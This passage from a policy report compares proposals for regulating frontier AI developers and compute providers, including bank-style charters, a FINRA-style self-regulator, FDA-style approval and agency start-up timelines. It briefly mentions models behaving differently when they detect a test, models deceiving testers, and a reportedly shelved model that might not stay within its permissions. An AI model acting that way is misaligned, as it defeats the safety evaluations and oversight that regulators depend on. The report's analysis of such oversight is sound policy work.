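Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that the technology could still lead to medical breakthroughs. The threshold lends that some support, since training the protein model AlphaFold 2 took less than a hundredth of 10^25 operations. Casar also rejected relying on companies' voluntary commitments, which he said "is not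 how this works in any other industry".

### A charter for every AI company

Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, published her National AI Charter Act on October 1 as a framework and has not yet introduced it as a bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). The framework combines supervision like that of national banks with pre-release testing like that for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons.

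Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal under which Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller companies, check that charter holders follow the rules, and manage federal testing. Charter fees would fund the authority, and every company would need reapproval after ten years.

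Companies would have to prove in isolated government facilities that their high-risk AI systems are safe, and get federal approval before releasing them. Executives would sign safety certifications every quarter, under penalty of perjury. Each company's board would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The government would shut down companies that broke the terms.

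Congress passed special laws to charter the first two national banks, in 1791 and 1816. Since 1863, a Treasury official called the Comptroller of the Currency has issued national bank charters instead. Jayapal would use the modern method for small AI companies and the older one for large ones, so OpenAI and Anthropic would each need Congress to vote for its charter.

A company's value is also a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. If investors valued Tern at $900 million, the authority would decide on its charter. A new investment could raise Tern's value above $1 billion and bring it before Congress, even if its model had not changed.

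The framework also covers copyright, surveillance, union rights and a tax on companies' use of personal data, which gives a wide range of businesses a reason to oppose it. Jayapal's office answers that separate bills on each problem have let lobbyists divide their opponents and stall the bills one at a time. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal writes that AI has grown too powerful for anything less than a "seismic shift". This explains why the plan is so broad, but not why Congress should vote on individual companies, which would give the same lobbyists more votes to try to influence.

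### Infrastructure or systems, but not both

Under the framework, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal wants to prevent chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. Banking law has a similar rule that generally keeps companies that own banks out of non-financial businesses.

Amazon would have to choose between its data centers and its own AI models. It rents out computing power through Amazon Web Services, offers AI models through Bedrock and develops the Nova models. If it kept the data centers, it would have to sell Nova or turn it into an independent company. That company could still rent chips from Amazon, but the two could not have interlocking executive boards or make exclusive bundling deals. Amazon could probably keep offering other companies' models through Bedrock, as long as selling access to a model did not count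 as owning it.

If Amazon kept Nova instead, it would have to give up its AI data centers. It would also have to leave retail, because the framework bars chartered AI companies from owning retail businesses. Amazon would almost certainly give up Nova. The table shows the same choice for other companies.

| Company | AI infrastructure | AI systems | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Data centers that it rents out | Nova | Gives up Nova |
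| Google | Data centers for customers and its own use | Google DeepMind's models | Gives up the models, since chartered AI companies could not run a search engine |
| Meta | Data centers mostly for its own use | Its own models | Gives up the models, since chartered AI companies could not run social media |
| CoreWeave | Data centers that it rents out | Not its main business | Changes little |
| Anthropic | Very little at the end of 2025 | Claude | Keeps renting and cannot build its own data centers |

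Jayapal presents the rule as a competition measure, but it would also help compute oversight. Google DeepMind now trains models on its parent company's chips, and Heim and colleagues warned that a company checking itself has reason to cheat. After a separation, every large developer would rent compute from another company, whose billing records would show how much the developer used. Tern could not avoid outside checks by building its own data center. The government would still have to require cloud companies to report those records.

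Cloud companies' investments in AI developers could weaken the separation. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each profits if its customer does well. The framework would ban "cross-equity stakes", but that phrase often means two companies own shares in each other, so the ban might not cover a cloud company that owns shares in a developer when the developer owns none in return.

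Congress would also have to define infrastructure. If Tern kept eight AI chips in its office for small experiments, a strict reading would make it an owner of both infrastructure and systems. A minimum size would solve that problem, but Congress would still have to decide whether making chips counts, because Nvidia makes them and also publishes its own models.

### Would a company that only rents out compute need a charter?

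As Broadband Breakfast points out, the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a business like CoreWeave would need a charter.

Jayapal's office says a company would need the charter to "operate AI". CoreWeave operates the machines on which its customers run AI, which is arguably different. Most of the reported conditions, such as testing before release and limits on training data, also make sense only for a company with its own models.

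The ownership rule suggests the opposite. If the rule is a condition of holding a charter, a company that chooses infrastructure presumably still holds one. CoreWeave is worth far more than $1 billion, so on this reading it would need approval from Congress to stay in business.

The first reading fits the conditions better, but oddly, it would let Amazon leave the charter system by giving up its models, even if the company kept renting out the chips that developers use for frontier training.

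Banking law offers a way around this. Under the Bank Service Company Act, federal regulators can examine certain work that outside firms do for banks, including data processing, as if the bank were doing it itself. With a similar rule, the Charter Authority could inspect a chartered developer's cloud company without requiring that company to have a charter. The rule would not help if Tern had no charter, so cloud companies would also have to be required to ask developers for one.

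The framework might also affect cloud companies indirectly. AI companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order. As with the SAFE AI Act's emergency power, a developer that had lost control of a model on rented chips would need its cloud company's help to stop it. The developer would therefore need the cloud company to promise to act on an inspector's order.

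### A self-regulator for AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. King & Spalding reports that leading AI companies have proposed such a body to oversee safety standards for frontier AI, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry. The Treasury has reportedly considered putting it under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

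FINRA is a private nonprofit, but it gets its power from federal law. Almost any firm that buys and sells securities for the public has to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects their records and can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm loses its right to deal with the public. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

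FINRA pays for this mainly with fees from its members, based on measures such as revenue, staff numbers and trading volume. It receives no tax money.

An AI version would need its own law, because the SEC can't use its authority over brokers to make OpenAI join a safety body. Until Congress passed one, membership would be voluntary, so Tern could decline to join and a member facing a large fine could leave.

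King & Spalding's account of the plan mentions no role for compute providers. This would matter a great deal if the body worked like FINRA, which can demand records from its members and the people who work for them, but not from outsiders. A body made up only of developers could ask Tern for its cloud bills if Tern had joined, but it could not make the cloud company produce them.

The FINRA model would suit cloud companies quite well if they had to join too. FINRA's rules require brokers to know the essential facts about every customer, and its inspectors check whether they do. Like brokers, cloud companies handle orders from many customers and can notice when one is unusual. The body could set a single standard for customer checks and collect reports from every provider, which would help it catch a developer that split its order among several of them.

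The main objection is that companies would write their own rules and pay for their own supervision, which creates an obvious risk of capture. The usual defense of FINRA is that the SEC supervises it. That defense would work for AI only if the SEC, or whichever agency took on the job, had enough AI experts to tell a strict safety rule from a weak one.

### The five coverage questions

In the table, "none reported" means that published accounts of the plan describe no such duty or power.

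| Coverage question | Sanders bill | National AI Charter Act framework | FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the compute provider have its own duties? | None reported for renting out compute. A provider that also sells advanced AI would need a charter. | It could not own AI systems as well. Whether it needs a charter depends on the definition of "AI company". | None reported. It would have duties if Congress made it join. |
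| Must it identify its customers, including domestic ones? | None reported | None reported | None reported, though FINRA requires this of brokers |
| Must it report facilities or large uses? | None reported. Sanders's separate moratorium bill provides for reports on AI data centers. | None reported | None reported |
| Must it refuse or stop an unlicensed customer? | None reported, although knowingly helping with an illegal run could be a crime | None reported. Inspectors could order a chartered company to shut a system down. | None reported |
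| Can the agency inspect and penalize it? | None reported for renting out compute | Only if it needs a charter, apart from possible orders to separate its businesses | Only if it is a member |

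## Does the FDA model fit AI and its compute suppliers?

Jayapal's charter plan borrows from bank regulation, and the industry's self-regulator would be modeled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. Other supporters of AI licensing prefer the FDA's drug approval system as a model. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

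The FDA model only partly fits AI. The FDA requires companies to prove that a drug is safe and inspects the factories that make it, and an AI agency could do much the same. But a drug trial tests a fixed product for a known use, whereas a frontier model changes often, has many uses and can do damage before its release.

### How a drug gets approved

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals, then tells the FDA that it wants to try it on people. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trials can begin. The FDA can stop them later by imposing a "clinical hold".

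Human trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 involves roughly 20 to 100 people and is mainly meant to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company and the FDA normally agree beforehand on an endpoint, the result the trial will measure. For a heart drug, the endpoint might be the number of deaths within two years.

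The company then submits its results in a new drug application. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, explains that FDA experts have 6 to 10 months to decide. The FDA can inspect the factory and refuse approval if the company can't make the drug reliably there. It approves the drug for particular uses, and the label must state those uses, the doses and the risks. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report serious side effects, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

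Congress built this system in response to disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its taste, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The law Congress passed the next year gave the FDA only 60 days to object to a new drug, after which the company could normally start selling it.

That deadline nearly let thalidomide, a sedative that causes severe birth defects, onto the American market. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the application by repeatedly asking for better evidence. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA more time and required companies to prove that their drugs worked and to wait for explicit approval. S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, would have let a developer release a model if the new office did nothing, so in this respect it was closer to the 1938 drug law than to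 the 1962 one.

The FDA's leverage comes largely from its control over sales. Hinton puts the cost of getting a drug approved at about a billion dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). A company that has spent that much earns nothing from the drug if the FDA refuses approval, so it has a strong reason to supply whatever evidence the agency wants. It will probably also seek approval for another drug later, so it has a reason to avoid a reputation for hiding bad results.

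### What the proposals would approve

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) made an early case for a new federal agency that would approve the most complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell or deploy them, and leave most others alone. Approval could cover a single use. For example, the agency might approve a self-driving system only for highways and penalize a company that marketed it for city streets.

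Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed a license for releasing a frontier model widely and compared this license to drug approval. They also considered a license for developing one, which might require the developer to protect the model from theft and assess the risks before training. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023 and would make sense only if models began to threaten public safety on a large scale.

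The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts. It compares general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers. Under its proposal, a developer would notify the regulator before a large training run and need approval before making the model widely available. Existing agencies would separately approve some uses, such as medical ones.

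*Certified Safe* is the strictest of the four. It borrows mostly from how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, with some ideas from drug trials, and would require approval before both training and release.

| Proposal | What needs permission? | When? | What would compute providers do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt | Complex, dangerous algorithms, sometimes for a single use | Before sale or deployment | No duties |
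| Anderljung and colleagues | Frontier models | Before wide release, and possibly before development | The licensing duties are for developers |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | General-purpose models and some high-risk uses | Before wide release, with notice before large training runs | Remove harmful models or report them |
| *Certified Safe* | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Before training and before release | Use certified data centers |

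### What would a trial measure?

Political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA's drug regulation, and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple version of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. One main reason is that nobody knows the full range of harms a model might cause, so it is hard to decide what to test. They did not reject the idea entirely, and thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help.

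Even when regulators know what harm to look for, they may need an impractical number of tests to rule it out. If a product fails with probability p each time and passes n independent tests in a row, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Tutt suggested a standard for self-driving cars of fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. A car could meet this standard by driving about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. That is a lot of driving, but miles and fatal accidents both have agreed definitions.

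Suppose a chatbot gets through a million test conversations without a serious failure. Its failure rate could still be three in a million, which would mean 3,000 serious failures a day across a billion real conversations. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but some users will try much harder than the testers to trick the model, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

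Drug trials have the same statistical limit. A trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that affects one in 2,000. The FDA can accept this because a rare side effect harms only the people who take the drug, and reports from doctors should reveal it over time. But a single failure of an AI model could be a catastrophe if it helps somebody make a pandemic virus.

The AI Now Institute (2024) concludes that the FDA's approach works best for particular applications of AI. It doubts that anyone can identify all the possible harms of the underlying general-purpose models in advance, and for these models it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole system. It also worries about "check-box certification", in which companies concentrate on passing the required tests.

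The FDA sometimes approves a drug because of an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and requires the company to confirm later that patients live longer or feel better. An AI agency could similarly test whether a model can help design a dangerous virus, without waiting for anyone to make one. *Safe before sale* proposes starting with lighter approval requirements and making them more exact as regulators learn.

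*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a scale of hazard levels modeled on those for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards. Federal agencies would publish the scale within six months.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether four common proposals are feasible: licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing. Stanford HAI's summary of the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that setting up a licensing agency and its testing standards could take months or years, so six months seems optimistic. Licensing could also hurt small companies and useful safety research. Many of the same concerns apply to the other three proposals, so choosing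 a lighter system would not avoid them.

Regulators can probably set reasonable endpoints for some dangerous abilities, because testers can compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. Setting one for loss of control will be much harder, since a model that can deceive its developer may also be able to deceive the tester.

### A product that keeps changing

Every pill of an approved drug should contain the same ingredients, and the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission before making a major change to the production process. But AI developers frequently change their models by fine-tuning them, connecting them to new tools or giving them more time to reason, and any of these changes can add abilities that the original tests missed.

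Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a short risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and before any large update. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can instead approve a plan of future changes in advance. Federal law has allowed this since 2022, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again. An AI agency could use such plans for routine updates, but a developer can't describe in advance an ability it doesn't expect.

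Slow reviews would be a problem too. *Certified Safe* assumed in 2024 that developers release a new generation of models every one to two years. Developers now update their models much more often, so a ten-month review might end after the developer had replaced the model.

Recalls would work only for some models. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons of a poisonous medicine. A developer that runs a model on its own or rented servers can withdraw it far more easily. But once a developer has published a model's files, nobody can recover all the copies, so approval before release matters more for these models than for almost any drug.

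### Harm before release

A drug company can generally make a new compound without asking the FDA, which gets involved when the company wants to give it to people. Training a model is similar to making the compound, but a model can be dangerous as soon as it is trained. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal it, and that developers often use models internally before releasing them.

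Thalidomide shows how much harm an exception for development can allow. Under the 1938 law, doctors could give an unapproved drug to any number of patients if they called it an experiment. According to Tutt, the American manufacturer distributed tens of thousands of doses before it applied for approval, and some American children were born with disabilities as a result. S. 5616 would have left a similar gap for AI models that developers use internally.

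Requiring permission before training would close much of this gap, but it goes further than the FDA does for drugs. The federal program for dangerous germs and toxins, which Anderljung and colleagues offer as a comparison, is a better match. Laboratories must register before they can possess these materials and must accept security checks and inspections.

Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, a developer would submit an application before training that describes the model's design and training data, the exact number of operations, and the planned safety and security measures. The developer would also predict what the model could do at several points during training, and might have to pause if the model proved more capable than predicted. These checks seem more useful than a single test at the end, although they depend on predictions that are often wrong.

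Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally cautious about new AI rules but calls one related idea practical in principle: requiring developers to evaluate their internal models before using them to build the next ones. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model passed. Under the FDA model, the government would do both, and the developer would have to supply the evidence.

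### Where compute suppliers fit

*Safe before sale* compares AI chips with medical devices, which carry unique identifiers so the FDA can trace them if something goes wrong. Advanced chips usually have unique numbers already, which would make it easier to set up a registry like the one Sastry and colleagues proposed. The report also cites Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, who proposed that cloud companies identify customers who place huge orders. It says little about what else cloud companies should do, because developers have the most control over a model's risks.

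*Certified Safe* compares AI regulation to aviation regulation instead. Aviation regulators certify aircraft factories as well as aircraft designs, and the proposal would extend similar certification to data centers that train or run covered models. The FDA also inspects drug factories, including those of outside companies that make drugs under contract. A cloud company is like a contract manufacturer in some ways, but unlike a manufacturer, which knows what it is making, it normally can't see the customer's code or data. Inspectors could still check the cloud company's security and customer records.

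The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA also collects information from ingredient suppliers in "drug master files". A supplier can send confidential details directly to the FDA, and drug makers can refer to the file without seeing it. AI Now suggests that this might help with regulating general-purpose models. It would also suit data centers, because a cloud company could file its security arrangements once, and every developer renting from it could cite that file in a license application.

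The four proposals don't seem to compare cloud companies with drug distributors, but it is a good comparison. A 2013 federal law generally allows drug wholesalers to trade only with businesses that have the required license or registration. A similar rule would require cloud companies to check a developer's license before renting it enough chips for a frontier training run.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has rules for chemical sellers that fit compute suppliers even better than the FDA model does. Some chemicals with ordinary industrial uses are also ingredients in illegal drugs, so their sellers must identify customers, keep records and report unusually large orders. Most buyers of compute also use it harmlessly, and the size of an order is often the best warning of misuse.

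Distributors can have strong reasons to ignore such warnings, since they earn more when they fill large orders. Federal rules require them to report suspicious orders of opioids, but many lawsuits accused the largest distributors of shipping enormous quantities without proper checks. In 2022, three of them agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle thousands of these claims. Cloud companies also earn more from large orders, so an AI agency would need to inspect their records itself.

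Suppose Tern Labs, the invented startup, has permission to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It asks to rent 50,000 chips for ninety days, enough for about 1.56 × 10^26 operations. The cloud company could ask about the difference before supplying the chips. If the agency ordered Tern to pause, the cloud company could confirm from power use that the run had stopped.

### Which parts of the FDA model to copy

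An AI agency could copy the FDA's burden of proof, factory inspections and monitoring after sale, which would be useful even with imperfect tests. It could not copy the usual drug trial, which uses one agreed endpoint to test whether a fixed product works for a stated use. The agency would have to accept more uncertainty when approving models than the FDA accepts for most drugs, and review them more often.

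Control over sales would also give an AI agency less power than it gives the FDA. A drug that nobody can sell is nearly worthless to its maker, but a developer can use an unreleased model to write software and help build the next model. In October 2026, 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI had shelved its newest model after tests raised concerns about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions. If a regulator had made that decision, OpenAI could still have used the model internally unless the law also covered internal use.

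An agency would have more power over developers if it controlled access to the compute they need for training. To do this, it would need compute providers to refuse large orders from unlicensed developers, as drug wholesalers must refuse orders from unlicensed pharmacies.

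## How long does a new federal agency take to start work?

A new federal agency can open within a few months, but it usually needs at least a year, and sometimes more than three, to make a new rule for private companies. S. 5616, the 2024 Senate bill, would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. If Congress passed the same text in January 2027 and everyone met the deadlines, those checks would start in about March 2028. At the pace of some past agencies and rules, they would start between 2029 and 2031, or later.

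### From enactment to the first fine

A cloud company can have legal duties before an agency is fully ready. The table shows which stages matter for the customer checks in S. 5616.

| Stage | Must it come before the customer checks? |
|---|---|
| The Senate confirms a head | Probably. The bill has the Under Secretary issue the standards. |
| Congress provides money | Not strictly, since other agencies could lend staff |
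| The office hires staff | Only enough people to write the standards |
| The office makes rules, with public comment | Yes |
| Courts decide lawsuits against the rules | No, unless a judge suspends the rules in the meantime |
| The office imposes its first fine | No, but some companies may ignore the rules until then |

S. 5616 authorized $50 million for the office. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

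Rulemaking is usually the longest stage. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments for a month or two, answers the main objections and publishes a final rule. The White House can review an important rule for up to 90 days, often once before the proposal and again before the final version. Companies then normally get at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, or 60 for a rule with large economic effects.

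Congress can avoid most of this delay by writing a duty into the law itself. S. 5616 did so only in part. It required cloud companies to follow know-your-customer (KYC) standards, but they would have nothing to follow until the Under Secretary issued those standards. It also required owners of large data centers to report each site's location and owner. That duty hardly needs a rule, but the bill gave the Under Secretary a year to set up a reporting procedure.

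### Four agencies

| Agency | President signs the law | Agency opens or takes over its main work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | November 25, 2002 | January 24, 2003 | 60 days |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | November 19, 2001 | February 17, 2002 | 90 days |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | October 11, 1974 | January 19, 1975 | 100 days |
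| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | July 21, 2010 | July 21, 2011 | 1 year |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started quickly because most of it already existed. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, and gave the regulatory half to the NRC. The staff kept their jobs, and the old licenses and rules stayed in force. Within two weeks of opening, the NRC ordered the operators of 23 reactors to shut them down and inspect their pipes for cracks.

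DHS also inherited most of what it needed. It absorbed all or part of 22 agencies with about 170,000 employees, most of whom joined on March 1, 2003. The customs and immigration laws they enforced didn't change. Tom Ridge, the first secretary, had already run a White House homeland security office for more than a year.

DHS was much slower when it had to regulate an industry for the first time. In October 2006, Congress gave it six months to issue security rules for high-risk chemical plants, and it published them in April 2007. But it then had to review each plant's security plan, and it didn't approve the first one until September 2012. In April 2013, the Government Accountability Office estimated that clearing the backlog could take another seven to nine years.

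The TSA had to hire most of its workforce from scratch. Congress created it two months after the September 11 attacks and told it to put federal screeners in every commercial airport within a year. It met that deadline at more than 400 airports by hiring over 50,000 people. It also took over the Federal Aviation Administration's existing security rules, and Congress let it issue emergency rules without first asking for public comment.

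The TSA's rush to hire raised the cost of one recruitment contract from $104 million to about $740 million. Its hiring is a poor guide for an AI agency, because a new screener needed only 40 hours in a classroom and 60 hours of training on the job. Those two and a half weeks would be too little time to train an expert on dangerous AI models.

The CFPB is the closest match for a new AI regulator, since it had both inherited powers and new ones. It took over consumer protection work from seven agencies, and it could examine large banks on its opening day. It had new authority over payday lenders and other nonbank companies, but two inspectors general had concluded that it could not use that authority until it had a director. The Senate blocked the nominee, Richard Cordray, in December 2011. President Obama appointed him without a vote on January 4, 2012, more than 17 months after signing the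 law. The CFPB announced its first enforcement action, against Capital One, in July 2012.

The fast starts depended heavily on inherited staff and rules. Under S. 5616, the new office would have inherited no rules and had only some staff on loan, and checking cloud customers would have been a new power. The office would therefore have resembled DHS's chemical program or the CFPB's work on payday lenders more than the NRC.

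### The deadlines in the AI bills

The FRONTIER Act row describes the July 2026 text, which Trahan has since revised.

| Bill | First deadline | When the main duties start | Who is in charge | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Office opens within 180 days | After the office issues standards, due within a year | An under secretary whom the Senate must confirm | $50 million, loaned staff and up to 50 special hires |
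| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill (2025) | Testing program within 90 days | Once the program starts | The Energy Secretary | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Main rules within 180 days | After one year for large developers, and later for the largest ones' outside assessments | An under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | Fees from large developers, for registration costs only |
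| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Emergency orders almost at once | After 18 months for most measures | The Commerce Secretary and CAISI | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | None reported | None reported | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | None reported |
| Sanders bill | Pause starts immediately | The pause ends once the department has staff and rules | A new cabinet secretary | None reported |

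Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has the shortest deadline for a working program, 90 days according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The Energy Secretary is already in office, so the program would not have to wait for a Senate vote. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that the bill calls only for a recommendation for a permanent system within 360 days, so the system itself would take much longer.

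The July version of the FRONTIER Act did not require a Senate vote on its under secretary, but it required public comment on every regulation. The House text allowed 180 days for several sets of rules, including minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and the licensing of independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private auditors that would assess the largest developers. That is very little time to write rules with public comment, especially for an official who might take months to appoint.

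The bill set no fixed deadline for those assessments. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first suitable one getting its license, and that year would not start if no qualified auditor applied. If the bill became law in mid-January 2027, developers would have until July 2028 to hire an IVO, even if one got its license on the day the rules were due. The first report could take another six months.

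Some duties could start sooner. After one year, a large developer could not build or run a frontier model without filing a statement of who owned it, and it would owe $10,000 for each day it failed to comply. Because this is registration rather than licensing, an under secretary with a small staff could probably manage it. A similar statement from cloud companies would be just as easy to process, but the duty applied only to developers.

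*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the November revision added AI that improves itself as a category of catastrophic risk. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in June that nobody has agreed on how to measure this. Rules about it are therefore likely to take longer than rules about cyberattacks.

The bills also differ in how a late start would affect developers. Under S. 5616, developers could keep releasing models while the office got ready. Under the Sanders bill, the pause on advanced AI would last until the new department was ready, so a two-year delay would extend the pause by two years. Companies would have a strong reason to want the department to open quickly, while opponents of AI development would have a reason to delay it.

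### If S. 5616 became law in January 2027

Suppose Congress passes S. 5616 again without changing it, and the president signs it on January 15, 2027. Fjordlight, the invented Norwegian developer, rents chips from an American cloud company. The bill sets three of the dates below: its deadlines run from the signing, the office must open within 180 days, and the standards are due within a year. The other dates are estimates of when the office would need to act to finish on time.

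| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 15, 2027 | The president signs the bill |
| May 2027 | The Senate confirms the Under Secretary |
| July 14, 2027 | The office opens |
| August 2027 | The office proposes KYC standards |
| October 2027 | Public comments close |
| January 15, 2028 | The office issues the final standards |
| March 15, 2028 | The cloud company has to check Fjordlight |

In this version, Fjordlight could finish four consecutive ninety-day training runs before anyone had to ask who owned it. According to Hashim and colleagues, some people think AI could train a more powerful successor by itself as early as summer 2027, just as the office would be opening.

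The schedule also leaves very little time for delays. If the Senate took until the fall to confirm somebody, the office would have to propose, revise and finish the standards in about three months. S. 5616 named nobody to do the Under Secretary's job in the meantime. The president might try to appoint an acting official, but the law on temporary appointments is written for replacing officials who die, resign or can't do their jobs, and whether it covers a position that nobody has ever held is unclear.

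The next table applies delays from past cases to the same starting date.

| If the office moved at the pace of... | First check on Fjordlight |
|---|---|
| The bill's own deadlines | March 2028 |
| The CFPB in getting a director, followed by eight months of rulemaking and the 60-day wait | April 2029 |
| The Treasury's rule on company owners | January 2030 |
| The CFPB in getting a director, making its first major rule and putting it into effect | November 2030 |
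| The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents | After April 2031 |

The CFPB's first major rule covered money that people send abroad. The Federal Reserve proposed it in May 2011 and the CFPB issued it eight months later, but it didn't take effect until October 2013, partly because the CFPB revised it after banks objected. A rule for cloud providers could be delayed in the same way if they said they needed more time to change their systems.

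The Treasury's rule requiring companies to report their owners closely resembles a customer check. Congress passed the underlying law on January 1, 2021, and the rule took effect on January 1, 2024. Older companies had until January 2025 to file. Four weeks before that deadline, a Texas judge blocked the law nationwide, and within months the Treasury exempted domestic companies. The Treasury had plenty of experience with financial crime, so an established agency can also be slow to put a new rule into practice.

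The slowest case is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which President Biden signed in March 2022. It requires operators of services such as power and water to report serious hacks to an existing part of DHS. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in June 2026 that, after four years, it was still not settled which incidents companies must report. This would be less of a problem for the KYC standards in S. 5616, because the bill lists most of the information that cloud companies must collect. It leaves more room for disagreement about which customers "could pose national security risks".

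A date around April 2029 seems reasonable if the bill is as controversial as the CFPB was. The office could move faster if the Senate confirmed its head quickly. The three later dates come from rules that affected many businesses, whereas a KYC rule limited to very large orders would affect few customers. S. 5616 has no such limit, so its rule would draw objections from cloud companies with thousands of small foreign customers.

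The first penalty would come even later. The CFPB announced its first a year after opening, even though it started with experienced bank examiners. The new AI office might take longer to find a violation because it would have no explicit power to inspect cloud companies' customer files.

### Who would do the work?

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing testing body, evaluate new models before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that this requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up. For example, if CAISI could test four models in three months and developers submitted ten, developers could release the other six untested.

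Under the MONITOR Act, the same shortage would instead delay the six models, because developers would need approval before each release. Developers would then complain to Congress, which could lead to more staff or weaker tests. The FDA faced a similar problem with slow drug reviews, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let it hire more reviewers.

Hiring AI experts is hard for any government. Most federal salaries are capped at roughly $200,000, and AI companies often pay researchers several times that. Federal agencies also take about 100 days on average to hire someone, not counting any delay for a security clearance.

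S. 5616 tried to address this by letting the Under Secretary hire up to 50 people outside the ordinary civil-service rules and set their pay. The bill authorized $50 million but did not say how many years it had to last. If each hire cost $400,000 a year including benefits, all 50 would cost $20 million, or two-fifths of that budget, in one year. The CFPB received about $160 million from the Federal Reserve before October 2011, but it had far more companies to oversee.

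An AI agency may not need to be very large. Representative Scott Franklin, an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the July bill focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier laboratories and suggested that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But it said the government still lacks the model access, testing methods and staff it would need.

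Checking customers requires different expertise from testing models. Someone who has spent ten years looking for shell companies among a bank's customers could review a cloud company's files without knowing how to test a model for biological risks. Such investigators are much more numerous than model testers and cost less to hire. S. 5616 required the office to have experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics but did not mention financial investigators. The Under Secretary could add other fields, and financial investigation would be a good choice.

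A government can impose AI rules without first creating an agency, as California did with SB 53. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and most of its duties began on January 1, 2026. It placed those duties directly on developers and required them to report incidents to the state's existing Office of Emergency Services.

About a year after the law passed, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California was still making basic choices about how to implement it, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The state will also need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The report's own contributors are a small example of the competition for experts. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, while others have gone to Anthropic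 and OpenAI.

### How Congress could shorten the wait

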